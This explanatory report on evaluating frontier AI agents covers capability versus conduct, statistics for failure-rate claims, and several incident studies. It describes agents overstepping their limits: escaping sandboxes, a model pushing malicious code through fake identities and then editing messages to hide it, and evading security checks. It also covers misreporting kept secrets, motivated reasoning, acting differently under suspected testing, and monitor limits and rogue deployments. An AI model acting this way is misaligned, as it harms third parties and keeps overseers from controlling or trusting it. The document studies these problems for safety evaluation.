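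The model can also change during this period. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's long simulated attacks. An inability claim based on the early version would have needed another test on the newer one, even though both had the same name.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI says it paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. Internal use worked as a test because access was limited and OpenAI was watching. With wider access and less monitoring, the same failures could have done damage before anyone noticed.

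Regulators have begun to cover this interval. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for and report on risks from internal use. METR took another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It designed the exercise to be repeatable on a regular schedule, whatever the companies release.

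### What a tester can do

A tester can report the score at several budgets and say whether it was still rising at the largest. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

which estimates how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 42% with 50 million has a g of about 6.6, so 42% is only a lower limit on its ability. On AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a further increase no longer brings harder tasks within the model's reach.

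To support a failure-rate claim, the developer should test the actual product, with its real scaffold, permissions and stored memory. For an inability claim, it should instead test the strongest setup that a plausible user could assemble. That setup may be very different from the product, so one test will rarely support both claims.

The developer can then state which changes void the result. METR did some of this for GPT-5 by defining incremental development. A fuller statement might limit the result to one version of the model, running as a single agent with no live internet access, no memory between sessions and a budget of $50 per attempt. The budget needs a token limit beside it because token prices fall. If the price halves, $50 buys twice as many tokens, which in AISI's illustration adds about five points to the same model's success rate.

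## What ability tells us about conduct

A capability score does not directly measure propensity, or how an agent tends to behave, even if the developer tests exactly the setup it will deploy. An agent that repairs a database by using a colleague's password without asking can get the same score as one that asks first. To find out how often an agent exceeds its authority, testers have to give it the opportunity to do so and record what it does. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring ability.

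In November 2026, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine an agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, is better at finding software flaws, yet it overstepped less than a tenth as often. Anyone who had predicted its conduct from its ability would probably have expected it to overstep more often than Mythos 5.

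A model that fails less often can still pose a greater risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended, including by staying within the limits people set. Both descriptions can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. If a model oversteps its limits a tenth as often as another but does twenty times the damage each time, it does twice as much harm on average.

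### Finishing a task and handling its data safely

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues scored ability and conduct separately. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks in areas such as customer support, staff onboarding and travel booking. There was no attacker, but the agents had access to more sensitive information than they needed. An AI judge checked each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data.

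In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to disclose. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every model ten times.

| Model | Correct (Singapore) | Safe (Singapore) | Correct (Korea) | Safe (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 43% | 93% | 58% |
| B | 97% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 47% | 98% | 57% |

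The figures are the share of criteria met. In both institutes' runs, a ranking by correctness puts the only safe model last.

The share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the model, the tasks and the institute. Success on a task was a poor guide to safety. In Singapore's runs of its own six tasks, 10 of Model A's 23 fully correct runs were also fully safe, compared with 21 of the 37 that were not fully correct. Some tasks may be easy to finish but hard to do safely, so this doesn't necessarily mean that success makes an agent careless.

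An agent that fails early may never reach the point where it could leak anything, so a weak agent could look careful. Baek and colleagues therefore left a safety criterion out of the score if the agent had not taken the step it concerned. This removed 19% of the safety criteria in one set of runs.

The two institutes got different results from the same models and task descriptions. On Singapore's tasks, Model B met every criterion in 58% of runs in Singapore's setup and 35% in Korea's. A leakage rate, like a cheating rate, depends on the setup as well as the model.

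Agents sometimes broke rules they had stated in their own reasoning. One agent handling a refund wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in its reply to the customer and afterwards recorded that it had kept them private. A quiz on the company's refund policy would probably not have exposed this problem.

### More occasions, more obstacles

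Long tasks give an agent more chances to overstep. If it has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so at each opportunity, it will overstep at least once in 2% of tasks with 20 opportunities and in 63% of tasks with 1,000. In practice, the chance varies from one opportunity to the next. An agent on a five-minute task may finish before it runs into a missing permission, while one that works for a day will probably meet several obstacles and have time to look for ways around them.

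A long run can also go wrong even though no single step looks alarming. An agent might list the folders on a shared drive, open one, copy a useful file and quote from it in a report to a client. Someone who approved each action separately might not notice that the agent was sending private information outside the company.

Reviewing the whole run helps, but finding the faulty step is hard. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to audit 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each and involving no attacker. In a typical failure, an agent that is rescheduling a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones. Its score fell to 36 when it had to find the risky steps and name the exact type of fault, even though answers within three steps of the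 right one counted. These results suggest that a monitor may recognise a bad run without knowing which action to block. They don't show how well a monitor would do during a live run, because most of the records were synthetic and all the runs had finished.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff and later restored caused trouble mainly because it was persistent. In one case, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. Under the contest's rules, entrants post results on a public website, and the model followed those rules instead. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. OpenAI says earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them.

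OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of new records. The disclosure seems to have done no damage, but nobody could undo it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model changed its approach to avoid the check. It was open about this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so anyone who read either would have known. A control that examined one action at a time could have passed every step.

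This conduct surfaced only in monitored internal use, and OpenAI warns that tests designed for models with shorter horizons may miss such actions. Many of the usual controls also check actions one at a time, blocking those on a forbidden list and prompting the user about sensitive ones.

Some of the changes OpenAI made concern ability as much as disposition. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. An agent that has forgotten an instruction to post only to the internal chat can break it without being inclined to disobey. Greater ability can therefore improve conduct through better memory, but it can also worsen conduct by making an agent more skilled at finding holes in a sandbox.

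OpenAI also gave its new monitor the power to pause a run and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. These misses included an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

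This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates. It also chose the replayed situations from failures it already knew about, so they are weak evidence about kinds of misconduct it has not yet seen.

### The attack on a real software project

AISI's cyber test of July 2026 was meant to measure capability. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and asked them to find a protected piece of data. It stopped the test after agents acted outside the exercise. A score for finding the data would not have recorded this conduct.

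UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

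The conditions encouraged this. The misuse filters were off, the internet was open, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Still, agents overstepped in some runs where they had the information to solve the task properly. The 21% rate therefore applies to hard and sometimes impossible tasks in a permissive setup, not to ordinary use. Other tests of this kind have also gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real systems.

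### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its main fault was a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for AISI.

The researchers went back to the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the scaffold's summary of the agent's work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

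With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task, but it continued the attack anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in 25 of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section that told the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

So information about the victim had no measurable effect on what Mythos 5 did, while a direct prohibition stopped it most of the time. With only 25 runs, the true rate at which it ignores the prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a real prohibition would usually be in the agent's instructions, not in a summary of its past work, and might have more effect there.

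The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence would probably make some mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Claude models also made fewer of these errors.

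Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no detailed information about Anthropic's training. If they are right, monitors that read a model's reasoning are less useful than they seem. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

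Six of the seven models in the main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. This result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the run. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every model faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models. But both sets of replays begin deep into a run that had already gone badly. To estimate a product's failure rate from the 83% figure, a developer would also need to know how often deployed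 agents reach such a position.

### Two clean records with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues next tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises that each began with a summary of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they read its reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
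|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a 0% attack rate. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an obstacle stopped it, such as an account it could not create. Its 0% is closer to evidence of inability than of restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations would get further. The two later OpenAI models in the table attacked more often.

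Ability matters to conduct because it determines which kinds of overstepping are possible, but a model that is able to overstep won't necessarily do so. Mythos 5.1, which followed Mythos 5, attacked in one run out of 300.

The last column relies on what the models wrote in their own reasoning, which may not be accurate. The researchers call it indicative.

### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of these exercises. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, mentioned this much more often. Their better records could reflect better training or a better ability to recognise when they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about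 the explanation.

The problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the 3.1% from the weakened sandbox may be too low.

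Suspicion can also make a measured rate of misconduct too high, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, capability results are more reliable than conduct results. Recognising a test does not enable a model to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, so a pass is still evidence of ability. Only failures become doubtful, because the model may have underperformed deliberately. In conduct tests, good results are doubtful, because a model that would overstep when unobserved can hold back and produce the same clean record as a model that never oversteps.

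Setting aside the runs in which the model suspected a test can greatly raise the upper limit on the violation rate. A tester with 300 runs and no violations has an upper limit of about 1%, by the rule of three. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 remain, and the limit rises to 22%. Discarding every suspicious run is very cautious, since a model may mention the possibility of a test without acting on it, but the remaining runs may still include some in which the model suspected a test and didn't mention it.

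Evaluators can partly counter deliberate underperformance by training a model on the test tasks, which may bring out hidden ability. They have no comparable method for conduct, because training a model to overstep would show only that it can, and testers want to know whether it would.

### Whether suspicion changes what a model does

A model might notice a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. The Mythos 5 replays tested this directly for one kind of suspicion, that the model's target was simulated. Editing the summary changed the model's statements about whether the target was real but not its actions, so the stated belief seems to have been more an excuse for those actions than a cause of them.

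Models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 did so while targeting real people, and OpenAI has reported such awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

The replays don't show how a model acts when it suspects that its conduct is being tested, because the edits concerned the target and not whether anyone was judging the model. Here the evidence points the other way. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that this suspicion generally leads models not to attack, and that it may partly explain Opus 5.5's good record. But this evidence is observational, and more cautious models might also be more suspicious for some other reason. Testing whether suspicion causes the restraint would require an experiment that raises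 or lowers it while keeping the rest of the situation the same.

In at least some runs, agents have clearly behaved differently because they suspected that their situation was not real. In the Singapore and Korea test, an agent could not open an airline booking site and decided that it must be in a demonstration. It made up reservation details and added the flights to the user's calendar.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, misconduct in a test deserves more weight than good conduct by a model that suspects it is being tested. The 60% attack rate is therefore better evidence about Mythos 5 than the 0% rate is about Opus 5.5.

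## Evaluation designs that could support claims about deployed systems

A developer can start with the claim it wants to make about a deployed agent and work back to the evidence, as in a safety case. Suppose a company's programmers give work to a coding agent, and its managers want to claim that "in this company's coding deployment, over three months, fewer than 1 task in 100,000 involves a severe unauthorised act." Before anyone can test this failure-rate claim, the company has to define each part of it.

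| Part of the claim | What the company must state | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model version, scaffold, permissions, memory and safeguards | Records showing whether any of these changed |
| Use | Which staff, which code and which kinds of task | A complete log of tasks |
| Harm | Which acts count as unauthorised and severe | A written definition that different reviewers apply in the same way |
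| Rate | Fewer than 1 task in 100,000 | Enough tasks, and a way to find nearly all the severe acts |
| Period | Which three months | For a future period, reasons to expect it to resemble the one measured |

The harm is the hardest part to define. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes two scales that METR used to classify real incidents for its Frontier Risk Report. The overreach scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and the deceptiveness scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection. The company could use both, but an agent that deletes a customer database by mistake has not knowingly overreached, so the company would also need a scale for damage, based for example on whether anyone can undo the act.

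The rate implied by a given number of severe acts depends on how many tasks the agent does. Suppose it does 10,000 tasks a day, or 900,000 in 90 days. Eight severe acts would keep the quarter's actual rate below a limit of 1 in 100,000, but a count that low could be luck. For the company to show with 95% confidence that the agent's underlying rate is below the limit, there could be at most three severe acts.

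| Severe acts found in 900,000 tasks | Upper limit on the rate per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.02 |

These limits assume that severe acts happen independently and that the company finds every one.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 will act autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low" and, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), extended the conclusion to future models within a stated scope. But Anthropic didn't give a number for the risk, so it is hard to say what observation would prove the claim wrong.

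### Grading tasks from the deployment's own logs

The most direct test of the coding claim is to draw tasks at random from the logs and have experts grade them. Anthropic has studied use on the necessary scale, analysing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people with a method meant to preserve their privacy. It looked at what kind of work people did and whether it succeeded. If that many sessions contained no severe act, the rule of three would support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of such acts per session.

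Anthropic was not looking for unauthorised acts, however, and experts could not read all 300,000 task records. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. METR's study of merge decisions, by comparison, covered 296 patches.

Expert grading works much better for common failures. If 5% of the agent's finished work needs serious repair, grading a random sample of 1,000 tasks will measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. That estimate would be a good basis for deciding which work to delegate.

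To find rare acts, the company could use an automatic screen to flag suspicious tasks. If the screen flags 1% of them, experts will have 9,000 task records to read in a quarter. That would take about 3,000 hours, which is full-time work for six reviewers. If they find three severe acts, they will have read about 3,000 records for each one.

The company then needs to know how many severe acts the screen missed. If it graded a random 3,000 of the unflagged tasks and found no severe acts, that would show only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged tasks involve one, so the screen could still have missed nearly 900. A better check is to plant records of known severe acts among the real records. If the screen flags all of 300 planted records, it probably misses fewer than 1% of acts like those. This is strong evidence if the planted acts resemble the real ones, but it doesn't show whether the screen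 catches kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

The logs also have to be complete and accurate. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs with personal information removed. Tamper-evidence matters a lot because an agent with wide permissions might be able to edit the record of its own work.

### Measuring the same agents on a benchmark and in use

A company that has already deployed several agents can compare each agent's record in deployment with its test score, then use that relationship to predict how a new agent will behave from its own score.

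| Agent | Unauthorised acts in a staged test | Severe unauthorised acts in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% of runs | 8 per 100,000 tasks |
| B | 2% of runs | 4 per 100,000 tasks |
| C | 1% of runs | 2 per 100,000 tasks |

The staged test is designed to tempt agents, so they overstep in it 500 times as often as in ordinary work. If the same ratio holds for a new agent, the company needs to show only that the agent oversteps in fewer than 0.5% of staged runs. That takes 600 staged runs with no overstepping, instead of 300,000 ordinary tasks with none.

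No developer seems to have published a study of this kind for severe acts. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) includes among its aims a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities. METR's merge study came close to such a study for quality of work, since it graded the same patches by automatic tests and by maintainers' decisions. On conduct, OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in production. This is encouraging because it connects a test to later use, but OpenAI doesn't give the figures needed to calculate a ratio.

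The prediction depends on the new agent having the same ratio as the old ones. An agent that is better at recognising tests could halve its rate in the staged test without behaving any differently at work, and the company would then predict half the true rate of severe acts. Three earlier agents are also too few to show how much the ratio varies. The company can learn the ratio only by using agents that exceed the limit it wants to claim, such as Agent C, which would commit about 18 severe acts in a quarter with 900,000 tasks.

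### Replaying past work

Before release, the company can run the new agent on tasks from its logs, in a copy of its systems with no connection to the live ones. With enough ordinary tasks, these replays could in principle support the whole claim. At an assumed $2 a task, 300,000 replays would cost $600,000.

The logs record only how the tools responded to the old agent. Once the new agent does something different, software has to make up the tools' responses, and the agent may notice, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's simulated hacking exercises.

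A version that needs fewer resources starts from situations in which an earlier agent misbehaved. OpenAI did this to test the new safeguards for its long-running model. It warns that a replayed run does not always lead to the same act, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. One replay without misbehavior is therefore weak evidence. A model that repeats an act in 30% of replays has a 70% chance of behaving well in a single replay, but only about a 3% chance of behaving well in ten in a row.

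Replays from known incidents are best for comparing two agents or two sets of safeguards. Suppose the company has six incidents on record and replays each one 50 times with each agent. If the misconduct recurs in 90 of the old agent's 300 replays and 9 of the new agent's, the new agent is about a tenth as likely to misbehave in those six situations. It could still misbehave more often overall if its greater ability gets it into situations the old agent never reached.

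### Releasing in stages

The company could instead start with a few users and low-risk permissions, then expand both as the system builds a track record. OpenAI did something like a staged release of its long-running model within the company, and paused it after the model misbehaved. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents would trigger another pause, or how severe they would have to be.

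A company making a numerical claim needs to decide in advance when the trial will end and what counts as "severe". If it can extend the trial until the record looks good, or redefine "severe" after a bad week, the 95% confidence limit is no longer valid.

One rule is to reject the agent at its first severe act and approve it after 300,000 clean tasks. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 would pass only 5% of the time, but an agent ten times safer than the claim requires would still fail about a quarter of the time. A longer trial allows a more lenient rule. If the company runs 900,000 tasks and accepts up to three severe acts, the safer agent passes about 99% of the time and an agent at the limit passes about 2%.

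Harm during the trial depends on how quickly the company notices a severe act. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent performs 20,000 more tasks during a two-day delay. If it is far worse than expected and commits a severe act in 1 task in 1,000, it will commit about 20 more before anyone stops it. Early stages should therefore be small enough for people to review everything the agent does.

Changing the system during the trial also affects the count. OpenAI, for example, made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. If the coding company made a change like this, it would have a slightly different system, so it would have to restart the count or show that the change could not have raised the rate of severe acts.

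### Incident reports and total use

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable tasks the agents did. If they had done a million, the rate would be nearly twice the coding company's limit, but if they had done a billion, it would be less than 1/500 of the limit.

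AISI's report on its July cyber test also counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but it gave the total number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate. Agents took these actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, under the test's conditions.

A useful incident report would give the number of tasks in the same period, broken down by the permissions the agents had, and explain how the developer searched for incidents and what share of use it searched. Without this information, a company that searches more thoroughly will seem to have worse agents. The dates in OpenAI's list are also hard to interpret, because a cluster in May and June could mean that later agents behaved better or that OpenAI had not yet found or published the later cases.

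Incident reports support claims of danger much more strongly, because one confirmed case is enough to establish such a claim. They also help developers and outsiders find out what caused an incident. For example, METR published a brief independent investigation of how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### A time horizon for one safety question

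General time horizons combine many kinds of work, but researchers can also measure a time horizon for one step in a safety case. Suppose the coding company relies on a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT). The company needs to know how much the agent could plan without writing anything down, so the relevant measure is the model's time horizon without CoT.

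*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a September 2026 attempt to measure the model's time horizon without chain-of-thought reasoning. The model had to give its final answer immediately on 37 benchmarks, 31 with very short answers and six with longer ones. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the suite was close to saturated. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the estimate depends heavily on how the analysis handles the shortage of hard tasks.

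| Treatment of the benchmarks | 50% horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 19 minutes |
| Remove the saturated benchmarks | 9 minutes |

There is some justification for adding imaginary benchmarks. Fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes, and the model would probably fail longer versions of the short puzzles it did badly on. But the number to add was a judgment call. With a single imaginary benchmark of 32 hours, the median estimate is 1.6 hours. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and AISI's estimate, based on mathematics alone, is 30 minutes.

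The earlier model GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the study that introduced the suite forecast that this kind of horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Progress has been faster than forecast, even allowing for the uncertainty.

Results also differ greatly between tasks. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable horizon, the median estimates ranged from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for judging another agent's actions. Adding 500 irrelevant numbers to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. A model can apparently use extra text, even irrelevant text, to do more reasoning that it doesn't write out.

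This kind of horizon can support one premise of a safeguard claim. If a severe act would take days of planning and the agent can do less than an hour's worth without writing it down, the plan will probably appear in its reasoning. The argument does not cover an act that a person could plan in ten minutes. Commenters on the post disagreed about where the danger starts. One thought 15 minutes was ample time to look for a way to escape, and another thought even an hour was too little for serious long-term planning against competent oversight. An agent also answers many times in a long run, so the horizon for one answer does not limit the whole run unless the agent cannot store intermediate results.

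### Assessing a whole company

A claim about one coding deployment doesn't cover the same model's other uses, including the developer's own use before release. METR's Frontier Risk Report therefore assessed companies instead of products. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

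The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also told METR how it used and monitored agents and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might.

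- **Means** are the harmful acts that agents are able to carry out. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' information about the work agents did for them.
- **Motive** is whether agents might attempt such acts. METR examined real incidents and the incentives that training creates, and put little weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or seem to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
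- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Part of the evidence was that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which made it likely that monitoring that reasoning would work.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. In METR's view, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

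METR's Frontier Risk Report concludes that small deployments are a danger but that agents could not make them last. METR's earlier time-horizon argument concluded that risk was low by forecasting what OpenAI's next models could do. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the internal models themselves, so it did not need a forecast to describe the present. The argument's structure also makes it less dependent on any one test, because uncertainty about agents' motives matters less if they lack the means to survive an investigation.

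The coding company's managers could learn from the report whether the developer's internal models are likely to cause trouble that would never appear in a customer's logs. The report can't replace the company's count, because it does not estimate how often agents overstep.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's later assessment of Anthropic concerned the speed of progress, which determines how long any safety claim stays valid. It followed a dispute over weaker evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk from automated research and development (R&D) was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the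 survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from people about how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, again rated the risk as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident this time because its best task-based evaluations had saturated.

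METR worked inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of agents. Anthropic refused a few requests.

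METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish centred on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
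| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

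METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting researchers and not yet by working autonomously. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

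Like most long-task benchmarks, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. However, further automation of research could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

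#### What the public could not see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted information. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

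Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap and worsen the risk that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for keeping technical details from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a government or a second reviewer bound to secrecy.

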